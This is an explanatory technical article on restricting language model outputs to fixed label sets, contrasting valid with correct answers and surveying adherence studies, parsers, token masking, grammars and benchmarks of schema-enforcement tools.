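# Restricting language models to a fixed set of answers: valid output and correct output

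## Closed answer sets, valid answers and correct answers

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Many uses of these models need something narrower than free text. A company may want each incoming email sorted into one of five queues, or a hospital may want one database row for each pathology report. Developers then give the model a closed list of permitted answers or a description of the required form, and they may add software that forces the model to comply. An answer is *valid* if the list or description allows it, and *correct* if it is true of the document or case it records. Software can almost completely guarantee that answers are valid, but it can't guarantee that they are correct.

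Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next token), given the text so far. In their example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" becomes 0.77. When a prompt asks a question, the question is the opening text and the answer is a likely continuation. A word can take several tokens, and in another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples a German title of 12 words comes to 27 tokens. A capital letter can also change which tokens make up a word,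 so "benign" and "Benign" may be different continuations with different probabilities.

### Label sets, enums and schemas

A *label set* is the closed list of values that an answer may take. Developers usually pass it to software inside a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values of an output. The usual language for this is JSON Schema, which describes documents in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields and their values. Here is a complete schema with a single field:

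```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "tumour_behaviour": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["benign", "malignant"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["tumour_behaviour"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The output must be an object, meaning a set of named fields, and its only field must be "tumour_behaviour", which must hold text. The *enum* lists the only values the field may hold, a "finite set of acceptable values" (JSON Schema, *Enumerated and constant values*). Under *JSON Schema*, a draft internet standard (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a value passes if it equals one of the listed elements, and two strings are equal only if they match codepoint for codepoint, which in practice means character for character.

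### Four outputs for one pathology report

Suppose that a tumour registry uses this schema. A model receives the text of a pathology report, a doctor's written findings on a tissue sample, and fills in "tumour behaviour". (A real registry would need more than two values; two keep the example readable.) The report in question describes a fibroadenoma of the breast, which is a benign tumour, so the entry should be "benign". The model might produce any of these:

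| Output | Valid | Correct | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"tumour_behaviour": "benign"}` | yes | yes | enters the registry |
| `{"tumour_behaviour": "malignant"}` | yes | no | enters the registry |
| `{"tumour_behaviour": "Benign."}` | no | yes, once repaired | fails the check; a simple rule can repair it |
| `{"tumour_behaviour": "see comment"}` | no | no usable value | fails the check; needs a retry or a person |

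The answer "Benign." is invalid because of its capital letter and full stop, though its meaning is clear. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, warns that a value's capitalisation can differ from the schema's even with enforcement switched on, and advises developers to ignore case when they compare values. A line of code that converts capitals to lower case and removes punctuation would make "Benign." valid, but it wouldn't check whether the answer is correct. Had the report described a carcinoma, the same code would have produced a valid but wrong entry.

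The two invalid outputs are *flagged failures*. Software can detect them and send them for retry or review, which takes time and money but leaves no false entry. The output "malignant" is an *undetected error*, a valid but wrong value that no schema check can find. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small language models, classifies such outputs as a separate error type, "wrong-valid-schema". *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends that operators report the rate of these errors separately from validity and accuracy.

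Undetected errors also occur in fields that take free text. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes a source that supports the occupations "country music artist" and "composer". If a model returns "American country music artist" for the first, its output passes every validator because the value is text, as the field requires. If anything, a closed label set makes such errors harder to spot. A reader might notice an odd phrase in a free-text field, but registry staff expect to see "malignant" thousands of times.

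### Adherence rate and value accuracy

Two rates keep validity and correctness apart. Take *n* outputs, and let $y_i$ be the value that the model gives for report *i*, $L$ the label set, and $t_i$ the reference answer, meaning the value that a careful reader of the report would record. Then

$$\text{adherence rate} = \frac{|\{i : y_i \in L\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{value accuracy} = \frac{|\{i : y_i = t_i\}|}{n}.$$

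For the four outputs above, the adherence rate is 2/4 and the value accuracy is 1/4. If every reference answer is in the label set, every correct output is also valid, so value accuracy cannot exceed the adherence rate. The gap between them is the share of undetected errors, which here is 1/4 because "malignant" is the only one. If the registry repairs "Benign." before scoring, the adherence rate rises to 3/4 and value accuracy to 2/4, leaving the gap unchanged.

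The reference answer $t_i$ appears only in the formula for value accuracy. A program can compute an adherence rate from the outputs and the list alone. In the July 2026 revision of their draft standard, Dusseault and colleagues forbid validation rules from accepting or rejecting a document because of "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the document under test. Here, the document under test is the model's output and the pathology report is a third factor, so a validator that consulted the report would not conform to the standard.

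A schema can also require an email address or a date, but these checks too cover only the form of the text. Dusseault and colleagues note that nobody should expect a validator to send an email to find out whether an address exists. Similarly, a well-formed biopsy date passes whether or not the biopsy took place on that day.

Adherence rate and value accuracy are independent. For example, a program that ignores its input and always writes "benign" has an adherence rate of 100 per cent. If 300 of 1,000 tumours are malignant, its value accuracy is 70 per cent, and all 300 errors are undetected.

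Measuring value accuracy requires someone to establish the correct values, which is slow and prone to error. For a benchmark comparing 21 models, Singh and colleagues built reference answers for more than 5,000 records through human review of the sources, with a language model as a second checker. Samples from the text records still indicated an error rate of about 3 per cent, and the team corrected the errors it found.

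Measured accuracy also depends on how a test treats near misses. Singh and colleagues require an exact match, so "United States" scores zero when the reference answer is "American". A closed label set mostly avoids this problem because the model and the reference use the same words. Singh and colleagues also give any invalid output a value accuracy of zero, so "Benign." counts as wrong. A developer can therefore raise measured value accuracy by enforcing the format, even if the model interprets the reports no better.

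*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes what looks like such a case. The outputs were tool calls, structured requests with which a model gets other software to run a function. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, enforcing the schema raised the share of well-formed calls from 0.845 to 1.000 and the accuracy of the calls from 0.520 to 0.575. The paper attributes the gain to calls that were already right in substance but that the parser had rejected for their form. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced well-formed calls every time without enforcement, and adding it changed their accuracy by 0.000. Three small models under one scoring method are too few to settle how enforcement affects accuracy in general, but the results show that a model can produce only well-formed calls and still get little more than half of them right.

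### Four levels of enforcement

Developers can hold a model to a schema more or less firmly:

- With *prompt-only* control, the developer states the label set or schema in the prompt, and nothing forces the model to comply.
- JSON mode guarantees that the output is readable JSON, but not that it fits any particular schema, so "see comment" gets through.
- Validation with retries means that software checks each finished output against the schema and repeats the request when the check fails.
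- *Token masking*, also called constrained decoding, sets the probability of every disallowed next token to zero during generation, so that the model can only write something the schema allows.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company moved along this list. Its customers had relied on prompts, repeated requests and open-source tools. OpenAI then added JSON mode in 2023 and token masking in August 2024. On its own test of complex schemas, its new model followed the schema 93 per cent of the time with training alone and 100 per cent with masking added.

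These improvements affect only the bottom two rows of the table. Retries catch "Benign." and "see comment", and masking prevents the model from writing "see comment". The output "malignant" still passes at every level. Masking can also increase the number of undetected errors, because a model that would have written "see comment" must now write "benign" or "malignant". A failure that would have been flagged then becomes either a correct entry or an undetected error.

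The providers acknowledge that a valid answer can be wrong, although a hurried reader could miss it. OpenAI's current documentation says developers need not worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value". This assurance covers only invalid values, and further down the same page OpenAI warns that outputs "can still contain mistakes". Google is more direct in *Structured outputs*, its equivalent page for the Gemini models, where it tells developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". The JSON Schema project recommends enums to improve the "reliability and accuracy" of data. Enums do keep out misspellings and stray categories, but they don't stop a model from giving a tumour the wrong permitted label.

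### Why records are the hard case

Someone who asks a chatbot about a pathology report often has the report to hand and can compare it with the explanation that usually comes with the answer. A registry entry is a single word, and the statistician who later counts the malignant tumours in each district, or the researcher who picks out patients with benign ones for a follow-up study, does not open the original report. Singh and colleagues warn that one error in a well-formed response can pass unnoticed into the systems that use it, and that invented content is harder to notice in a JSON field than in prose because it looks structurally right. The best model in their test matched only 83.0 per cent of values on text sources.

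The errors also do not cancel out when people add up the entries. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tumours are malignant and that the model mislabels 5 per cent of each kind. It labels 95 malignant tumours and 45 benign ones as malignant, so the registry shows 140 malignant tumours instead of 100. The model's adherence rate is 100 per cent and its value accuracy is 95 per cent, but about a third of the tumours listed as malignant are benign, and somebody would have to go back to the pathology reports to find out which ones.

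## How often models stay in the label set when only asked

In six studies from 2024 to 2026 where models were instructed only by prompt to stay in the label set, the share of invalid outputs ranged from 0 of 14,220 to 42 of 60. For Llama 3.1 8B alone, it ranged from 0 to 36.6 per cent, depending on the task.

### Measured rates

The easiest version of the task is to pick one label from a short list. Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026), in *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, had six models rate 474 reviews of four London restaurants on a five-label scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Each model rated each review ten times. The team then repeated the exercise with seven labels and with a score between −1 and 1, which made 14,220 outputs per model. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, produced no invalid outputs.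 Neither did three of the five open models, all of which run on one consumer graphics card. Qwen 3.6 35B produced 4 and Ministral 3 8B produced 155. (The figure before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

If the outputs were independent, zero failures in 14,220 would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3/14,220, or 1 in 4,700, at 95 per cent confidence. But the same 474 reviews recur 30 times each, so the upper limit for new reviews is higher.

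Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on 7,639 questions in English and Chinese, using four different prompts. Each question describes an event with a bad outcome and asks how responsible a character is, or how much to blame. The allowed answers are "high", "medium", "low" and "no". Overall, 98.49 per cent of outputs were valid. The nearly 15,000 invalid outputs were unevenly spread. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 gave a valid answer every time, but InternLM2.5 1.8B did so only 81.61 per cent of the time on the blame questions when the prompt told it to review its first answer.

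Even with a much longer list, a model may rarely answer outside it if it has been trained on the labels. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, sorted messages between buyers and sellers at a large online marketplace into 112 topics. They had GPT-4o label about 25,000 conversations, then trained three smaller models on those labels. Nothing forced these models to stay in the list, but they had seen its labels many times in training, so this is a more favourable case than prompting alone. On 39,172 test items, the 1B model wrote a label from outside the list 42 times, the 4B model 54 times and the 8B model 100 times (0.26 per cent).

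Adherence is far worse when small models must follow both an unfamiliar coding scheme and an output format. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, analysed messages between schoolteachers and an AI assistant. The prompt contained a three-level codebook, and the model had to return every applicable code in JSON. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed on 2.9 per cent of messages, Qwen 2.5 7B on 7.7 per cent, Mistral 7B on 16.3 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B on 36.6 per cent. These failures include only empty or unreadable outputs, not misworded codes in readable JSON, so adherence under exact matching would be lower than these figures imply.

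The highest failure rate comes from the smallest test. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models of 1B to 8B parameters on descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks. The models had to name the STRIDE categories that applied to each threat. STRIDE is a security scheme that sorts threats into six types, such as spoofing and tampering. In one set-up, Llama 3.2 1B made ten attempts at each threat, and 42 of its 60 outputs were invalid. Other tests used a single attempt per threat, so one invalid output changes the failure rate by 16.7 percentage points.

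Three of these studies used Llama 3.1 8B:

| Study | Required output | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, direct answer | one of four labels | 0% |
| Yu and colleagues, reasoning first | one of four labels, after the reasoning | 2.0–13.7% |
| Pourhanifeh and colleagues | one or more of six categories | 0–5.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | codes from a three-level codebook, in JSON | 36.6% |

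The studies also define invalid output differently, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from the task. Still, the table shows that a model's adherence rate on one task poorly predicts its rate on another.

### What invalid outputs look like

Many invalid outputs are paraphrases of a permitted label. For example, the codebook for teachers' messages contains "English Language Learners (ELLs)" and "Generate Formative Assessment", but Liu and colleagues received "ELL", "ELLs" and "MLL" for the first and "Formative Test" for the second. Someone can compile a lookup table to convert these to the permitted labels.

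Other outputs are invented labels that look as if they belong on the list. The most common inventions in the marketplace study were "shipping-issue", "shipping-label" and similar compounds of familiar words, and the 8B model produced 29 different ones. Models asked for medical codes likewise write codes that look right but don't exist. Kasliwal and Singh use software that converts frequent inventions to the permitted topic nearest in meaning, or discards them. Conversion makes the output valid but requires a guess. If a list has separate topics for late and damaged parcels, "shipping-issue" could refer to either, and if the guess is wrong, an error that would have been flagged goes undetected.

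Models also give several answers when the task allows only one, such as "neutral to very_positive" for a restaurant review. The threat study allowed several categories, but some outputs listed two different sets for the same threat.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues found that some responses described the threat, or explained the STRIDE categories in general, without choosing a category. In others, the explanation contradicted the choice, for example by describing spoofing and then answering "tampering". The team read every output by hand and counted these contradictions as invalid. A schema check would accept them because "tampering" is in the label set, so it would report a lower failure rate.

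An output can also stop too soon. The threat study had a 100-token limit, and some answers ended before the classification was complete. Others were blank or contained only symbols. In *Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification of Online Vaccine Concerns*, Zhu, Stureborg and Dhingra (2024) asked a model for up to 24 answers at once. For each passage from an anti-vaccination blog, the model had to return a map that marked every concern on a list "Yes" or "No". Some outputs could not be read as a map, and some left concerns out.

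### How the parser changes the rate

A parser is the program that turns a model's text into a label. A strict parser accepts an output only if it equals a label character for character. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used a lenient one, which works as follows:

1. It removes markdown emphasis, a leading "Sentiment:" and surrounding punctuation, and ignores differences in capitals, spaces and hyphens. If what remains is a label, it accepts the output.
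2. Otherwise it searches the text for labels, longest first, so that "very positive" does not also count as "positive".
3. If it finds exactly one distinct label, it accepts that label. If it finds none, or more than one, it rejects the output.

Here are five possible outputs for the restaurant task, with what each parser would record:

| Output | Strict parser | Lenient parser |
|---|---|---|
| `very_positive` | very_positive | very_positive |
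| `**Sentiment: Very Positive.**` | rejected | very_positive |
| `The review is not positive.` | rejected | positive |
| `neutral to very_positive` | rejected | rejected (two labels) |
| `mixed` | rejected | rejected (no label) |

The adherence rate is 20 per cent with the strict parser and 60 per cent with the lenient one. The lenient parser recovers a good answer from `**Sentiment: Very Positive.**`, which the strict parser would discard. But it also records "The review is not positive." as "positive", an undetected error.

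The lenient parser used by Yu and colleagues would give a third figure for the same five outputs, 80 per cent. They asked for the answer inside a special marker, and where the marker was missing or unusable, their program took the last label word anywhere in the text. Under that rule, "neutral to very_positive" becomes "very_positive". The rule is riskier with their own label set, because one of the four labels is the ordinary word "no". If a model's reasoning broke off right after "there was no warning", the program would record that the character bore no responsibility.

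The choice of rules can affect later results. In the restaurant study, three replies joined a label to a word from outside the list, as in "exceptionally_positive", and the team read them as the plain label. One of these replies widened the gap between Ministral 3 8B's two lowest-ranked London restaurants from 0.00003 to 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 4. Both gaps are tiny, but the order of the restaurants depends on them.

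### Accuracy after dropping invalid outputs

Researchers often remove invalid outputs before they compute accuracy. This can flatter a model, because

$$\text{value accuracy} = \text{adherence rate} \times \text{accuracy among valid outputs},$$

and a study that drops invalid outputs reports only the last term.

Suppose two models classify 100 pathology reports, 70 easy and 30 hard. Model A always gives a valid answer and labels 66 of the easy reports and 14 of the hard ones correctly. Model B gives the same answers on the easy reports, but on every hard one it writes a paragraph about the difficulty and gives no label. If we exclude invalid outputs, A scores 80 per cent and B scores 66/70, or 94 per cent. Yet B did no better than A on any report, and its value accuracy over all 100 is 66 per cent.

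A registry might still prefer model B. It sends 30 reports to a person and enters 4 undetected errors, whereas A sends none and enters 20. Neither 94 nor 66 per cent shows this, so a useful evaluation counts correct entries, undetected errors and flagged failures separately for each model.

Counting invalid outputs as wrong reverses one published comparison. On the responsibility questions of Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B matched the human label in 36.07 per cent of valid outputs when it answered directly and in 39.90 per cent when it reasoned first. But all of its direct answers were valid, while only 87.83 per cent of its answers after reasoning were. Its accuracy over all questions after reasoning was therefore 0.8783 × 39.90, or 35.0 per cent, which is about 1 point lower than when it answered directly, not almost 4 points higher. Readers can make this correction because Yu and colleagues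 publish the valid-output rates next to the accuracies.

In a more extreme case from the threat study, a 1B model adapted to telecommunications reached 83.33 per cent accuracy, the highest in the tests with one attempt per threat. Four of its six outputs were invalid, so the score rests on two threats. To prevent such results from topping the ranking, Pourhanifeh and colleagues rank models by F1 (which penalises both missed and wrongly added categories) multiplied by the share of valid outputs. This adjustment cuts the model's score from 75 to 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B ranked highest on the adjusted measure, with 68.75 per cent and no invalid outputs.

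Failures don't seem to occur at random, so accuracy among valid outputs may not be a fair estimate of how well the model judges the other cases. Some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures on teachers' messages came from one-word inputs such as "continue", which give the model little to classify. In the restaurant study, the London reviews on which Ministral 3 8B produced at least one invalid output had an average rating of +0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, against +0.28 for the rest, so dropping them would remove mostly favourable reviews. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tried dropping such reviews in a second test, which averaged three models' ratings of 600 reviews of twelve Madrid restaurants. Excluding every review with any invalid output removed 43 reviews and changed which restaurant came first.

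### What raises and lowers adherence

Larger models are usually better at staying in the label set. In the threat study, most of the invalid outputs came from the 1B and 3B models. Zhu and colleagues found failure rates near zero for two versions of GPT-4, but the 7B and 13B Llama 2 models failed so often that the team judged them unusable for the task.

In the marketplace study, however, the larger model did worse. Its 8B model wrote 100 invalid labels, and its 1B model wrote 42. That difference would be too large for chance if the test items were independent, but many items are successive stages of the same conversation, so one odd label may recur several times. Model family seems to matter as much as size. Under the four prompts of Yu and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B never gave an invalid answer, while DeepSeek-R1 70B's rate of valid answers fell to 89.50 per cent on one combination of prompt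 and task.

Asking a model to reason before answering tends to lower adherence, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B. Longer responses may make the model less likely to end in the required form, though Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B is an exception on the responsibility questions, where its adherence rose from 95.78 per cent with a direct answer to 97.26 per cent with reasoning. Its developers trained it to reason before answering, so it may adhere less well when told to answer directly.

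The evidence that longer lists cause more failures is weak. Of Ministral 3 8B's 155 invalid outputs on the London reviews, 144 came from the five-label prompt and at most 11 from the seven-label one. The prompts were also worded differently. The five-label prompt included the instruction "a single label and one word", which is awkward when two of the labels are "very_positive" and "very_negative". How much the model must write may matter more than the length of the list. The marketplace models chose a few topics from 112 and rarely gave one outside the list, whereas Zhu and colleagues needed extra measures to get a complete map of answers in one request.

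Training on the labels or on schemas probably helps, but none of the six studies isolated its effect. The marketplace models had this training and did well on a long list of labels. OpenAI's model also had it but reached only 93 per cent without masking.

The evidence on examples conflicts. Zhu and colleagues added a sample output to the prompt, in exactly the form that they wanted back, and failures fell sharply in all five models. In the threat study, examples often made small models worse. The effect also depended on the chat template, the set of markers that separates instructions from the user's message in the way the model saw during training. The table gives the share of invalid outputs over 60 attempts:

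| Model | No examples, no template | No examples, template | Examples, no template | Examples and template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.0% | 0% | 11.7% | 26.7% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 0% |

Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that templates generally improve adherence. In their results, the template improved adherence for both Llama models without examples and for Foundation-Sec, a model adapted to cybersecurity, with examples. It reduced adherence for the two Llama models with examples. This may be because the prompt asked for a plain list of categories, but its examples used a code of letters and symbols, with "S{X}" for "not spoofing" and "I{O}" for "information disclosure applies", which left a small model with no clear pattern to copy. Each figure in the table is based on only six threats, so the table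 is better evidence that these settings interact than of how large the effects are.

Retrying fixes many invalid outputs, but only if the model's answers vary between attempts. How much they vary depends on the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in choosing each token. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so a repeated request normally fails in the same way. Zhu and colleagues therefore retried only at higher temperatures, up to ten times, even though their labels were most accurate at zero. In the restaurant study, ten attempts at a temperature of 1 gave at least two valid answers for every review from every model, but at zero, Ministral 3 8B failed all ten attempts on eight of the London reviews.

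## How token masking enforces a schema and where the guarantee stops

In principle, token masking makes retries for invalid output unnecessary, because it blocks any token that would break the schema. But the guarantee covers only the schemas that the masking software can handle. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested masking tools on 1,240 large schemas from public code, and the best open-source tool produced valid output for 41 per cent of them.

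### The masking loop

Most masking tools follow the same steps:

1. Compile the schema. Before the model writes anything, the software turns the schema into a state machine or a grammar, two kinds of rule system that define every text the schema allows.
2. Set the current state, a record of where the text so far stands in those rules. At the start, the only possible continuation is usually an opening brace.
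3. Find the allowed tokens for that state.
4. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
5. Renormalise, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
6. Sample one token from what remains.
7. Advance. The software adds the token to the text, updates the state and returns to step 3. The loop ends when the program samples the end marker, which the mask permits only once the text is complete.

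Step 3 needs an exact rule, which *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) gives: a token is permissible if the text, with that token added, is still the beginning of at least one complete valid text. Write $s$ for the text so far, $C$ for the set of complete texts that the schema allows, and $p(t)$ for the probability that the model gives to token $t$. Then

$$A(s) = \{t : st \text{ begins some text in } C\}, \qquad p'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u)} & \text{if } t \in A(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

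Most software does steps 4 and 5 together. A model produces a raw score for each token, and a standard formula converts the scores to probabilities. Before the conversion, the software adds minus infinity to the score of each disallowed token and leaves the other scores unchanged, as *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes. The disallowed tokens then get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens add up to 1.

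### Three labels, token by token

Suppose that the tumour registry's enum has three labels, "benign", "borderline" and "malignant", and that the model's vocabulary splits them into `ben`+`ign`, `border`+`line` and `mal`+`ign`+`ant`. The state machine for the value looks like this:

```
start ─┬─ ben ───── ign ────────── " ── }
       ├─ border ── line ───────── " ── }
       └─ mal ───── ign ─── ant ── " ── }
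```

The output already contains `{"tumour_behaviour": "`, where the schema left no real choice. The pathology report again describes a fibroadenoma, so the right label is "benign". With made-up probabilities, the loop might run as follows:

| Value so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Ben` 0.50, `ben` 0.30, `see` 0.10, `mal` 0.06, `border` 0.04 | `ben` 0.75, `mal` 0.15, `border` 0.10 |
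| `ben` | `ign` 0.97, `efit` 0.03 | `ign` 1.00 |
| `benign` | `"` 0.80, ` tumour` 0.20 | `"` 1.00 |
| `benign"` | `}` 0.99, `,` 0.01 | `}` 1.00 |

The model's most probable first token is `Ben`, the start of "Benign", which is not in the enum. The mask removes `Ben` and also `see`, the start of "see comment". The three remaining tokens had a combined probability of 0.40, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.40 so that they sum to 1.

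The token `ign` completes a label after `ben`, but after `mal` it produces "malign", which still needs `ant`. No fixed list of allowed tokens could handle both cases, so the software has to track the state.

The first token also determines the answer. In 15 per cent of runs the program would pick `mal`, and the mask would then force it to finish the word "malignant", an error that would go undetected. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking can also change how likely the model is to give each answer.

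In most real vocabularies, several token sequences can spell the same label, such as `b`, `en` and `ign` for `benign`. Some tokens also span two parts of the output, such as a closing quotation mark and a brace. Masking software therefore has to check the characters in each token against the schema. Faster tools work out in advance which tokens each state allows, instead of testing the whole vocabulary at every step. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which describes the new version of a widely used open-source tool, reports that this version compiles most JSON schemas within a millisecond.

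Masking can speed up generation. Once the output reaches `ben`, only one label is possible, so the software can fill in the rest without running the model. In tests by Geng and colleagues on schemas for function calls, the tool Guidance used this shortcut and took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without masking. Two other tools, llama.cpp and Outlines, took about 30 milliseconds.

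### Scoring every label

For a short label set, a developer can skip generation and compute each label's probability instead. The program appends each label to the prompt separately and multiplies the probabilities of the label's tokens. With the numbers in the table, "benign" and its closing quotation mark would score 0.30 × 0.97 × 0.80, or about 0.23. If "malignant" scored 0.05 and "borderline" 0.02, the program would record "benign".

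This method always gives a valid label and shows how close the other labels' scores were. It can choose a different label from masking, which selects the first token before taking the rest of the label into account. The number of scores grows with the list, so 112 topics require 112 scores for each message. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities. It is poorly suited to whole records, because ten fields with three labels each have 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations. In practice, the program would have to fill in one field at a time, and it couldn't use this method for free-text fields.

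### Why nested data needs a grammar

The diagram above shows a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no memory beyond its current state. A finite-state machine can represent any enum because the list of labels is finite. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) notes that Outlines compiles schemas into finite-state machines, whereas XGrammar uses a compiled grammar.

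A finite-state machine can't enforce a schema that refers to itself to any depth. For example, a laboratory may divide a tissue sample into parts, divide those parts again, and want the record to follow the division however deep it goes. Each level opens a bracket that the output must later close. A machine with 100 states that reads 100 opening brackets passes through 101 depths, counting the start, so it must be in the same state at two of them, say 40 and 70. If it accepts 40 closing brackets after 40 opening ones, it must also accept 40 after 70, which leaves 30 brackets open. A machine with more states has the same problem at a greater depth.

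A context-free grammar avoids this problem because its rules can refer to themselves:

```
part   →  { "name": text, "parts": [ list ] }
list   →  nothing  |  items
items  →  part  |  part , items
```

A part contains a list, which may contain further parts, nested to any depth. To apply these rules, software keeps a stack of notes. When it enters an inner part, it puts a note on top of where to resume in the outer one. When the inner part closes, it removes the note and resumes there. The stack can grow as deep as the data, so the software always knows how many brackets remain open. In 2024, OpenAI gave support for this kind of nesting as a reason for choosing grammars, with the example of a web page whose elements can contain other elements.

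Converting a schema to a grammar is fairly mechanical. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a version in which an object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, an array becomes a rule that repeats itself, and a choice between types becomes a set of alternatives.

If a developer caps the nesting depth, a finite-state machine can track the brackets, but it may become very large. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *DConstrain* that a machine for $g$ kinds of bracket, nested up to $d$ deep, needs $1 + g^0 + g^1 + \dots + g^d$ states. For JSON's two kinds of bracket and a depth of ten, that is 2,048 states, not counting those needed for field names or values.

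Field order is a worse problem. JSON Schema lets the fields of an object appear in any order, so a state machine must track which ones the model has already written. With $k$ required fields, there are $2^k$ possible sets of written fields, or more than a million for 20 fields. Cao and colleagues show that a grammar can also grow exponentially, so replacing the state machine with a grammar doesn't help. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the problem by making the model write fields in a fixed order.

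Context-free grammars cannot express some rules in general. In a case study published by JSON Schema (2025), the masking-software company .txt lists bans on repeated items in an array and conditions that make one field's rules depend on another field's value. The company was still working on these features in December 2025 and believed that no other tool enforced them during generation. Developers can work around simple cases, however. If only malignant tumours need a stage, the developer can define one record type for benign tumours, without a stage, and another for malignant tumours, with one, and let the model choose between them.

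### How many real schemas the tools can handle

In 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model had scored 100 per cent with masking on a test where a GPT-4 model from June 2023 had scored below 40. OpenAI also noted that the masking feature supported only part of JSON Schema, so the score does not show how well the feature handles schemas outside that part.

Geng and colleagues measured how much this matters. They collected 9,558 real schemas, ran six masking systems on most of them, and separated several things that the word "support" can mean:

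- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a tool processes without rejecting them or crashing.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the output in the test is actually valid. This is the most useful measure of schema coverage.
- True coverage is the share for which the tool permits exactly what the schema permits. It is hard to measure because most schemas allow infinitely many outputs.
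- The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It estimates how far a developer can trust a tool that has accepted a schema.

The next table shows the results for two of the collections. The first contains short schemas for function calls, and the second contains schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields. Each cell gives declared coverage, empirical coverage and compliance rate, in per cent:

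| System | Function calls | Large GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 100 / 90 / 90 | 100 / 13 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 / 98 | 60 / 41 / 69 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 / 97 | 61 / 39 / 63 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 / 93 | 69 / 28 / 41 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 / 96 | 47 / 3 / 6 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 / 100 | 9 / 9 / 100 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 / 100 | under 1 per cent declared |

Every system did well on the short schemas, which resemble a registry with a flat list of enum fields more than the large ones do. On the large schemas, the commercial systems rejected almost everything, but OpenAI's output was valid for every schema its system accepted. The open-source tools accepted far more schemas but often failed to produce valid output. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts, since Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds for compiling and 40 for generating.

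The open-source tools all ran on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, while OpenAI and Gemini used their own models, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The tools have also changed since early 2025. The benchmark is hosted in the code repository of the Guidance project, whose tool performed best.

Empirical coverage also has a weakness because it rests on one output per schema. A tool that enforces only some of the rules still gets credit if the model happens to follow the rest. To look for such gaps, Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with documents marked as valid or invalid. A tool is *over-constrained* if it blocks a valid document and *under-constrained* if it lets an invalid one through. If a schema limits a patient's age to between 0 and 120, a tool that blocks "0" for a newborn is over-constrained, and one that allows "430" is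 under-constrained.

The test suite covers 45 features of JSON Schema. This table counts the features for which each kind of failure occurred at least once:

| Tool | Failed to compile | Over-constrained | Under-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar compiled nearly everything but was under-constrained on 38 features, meaning it allowed some output that the schema forbids. For a registry, this is more dangerous than a compile error, which stops the project on its first day, because a missing rule may go unnoticed until an impossible age appears in the data.

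More recent versions of XGrammar still have such gaps. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues ran one on 305 schemas that their own tool had rejected as too difficult. XGrammar accepted 298, and for 124 of those the team found at least one complete text that XGrammar allowed and the schema forbade. One schema required a value to match exactly one type from a list that included "integer" and "number", but XGrammar allowed 0, which matches both. The results show that a tool can accept a schema without enforcing all of it, but not how often XGrammar fails in general, because these schemas were hard cases.

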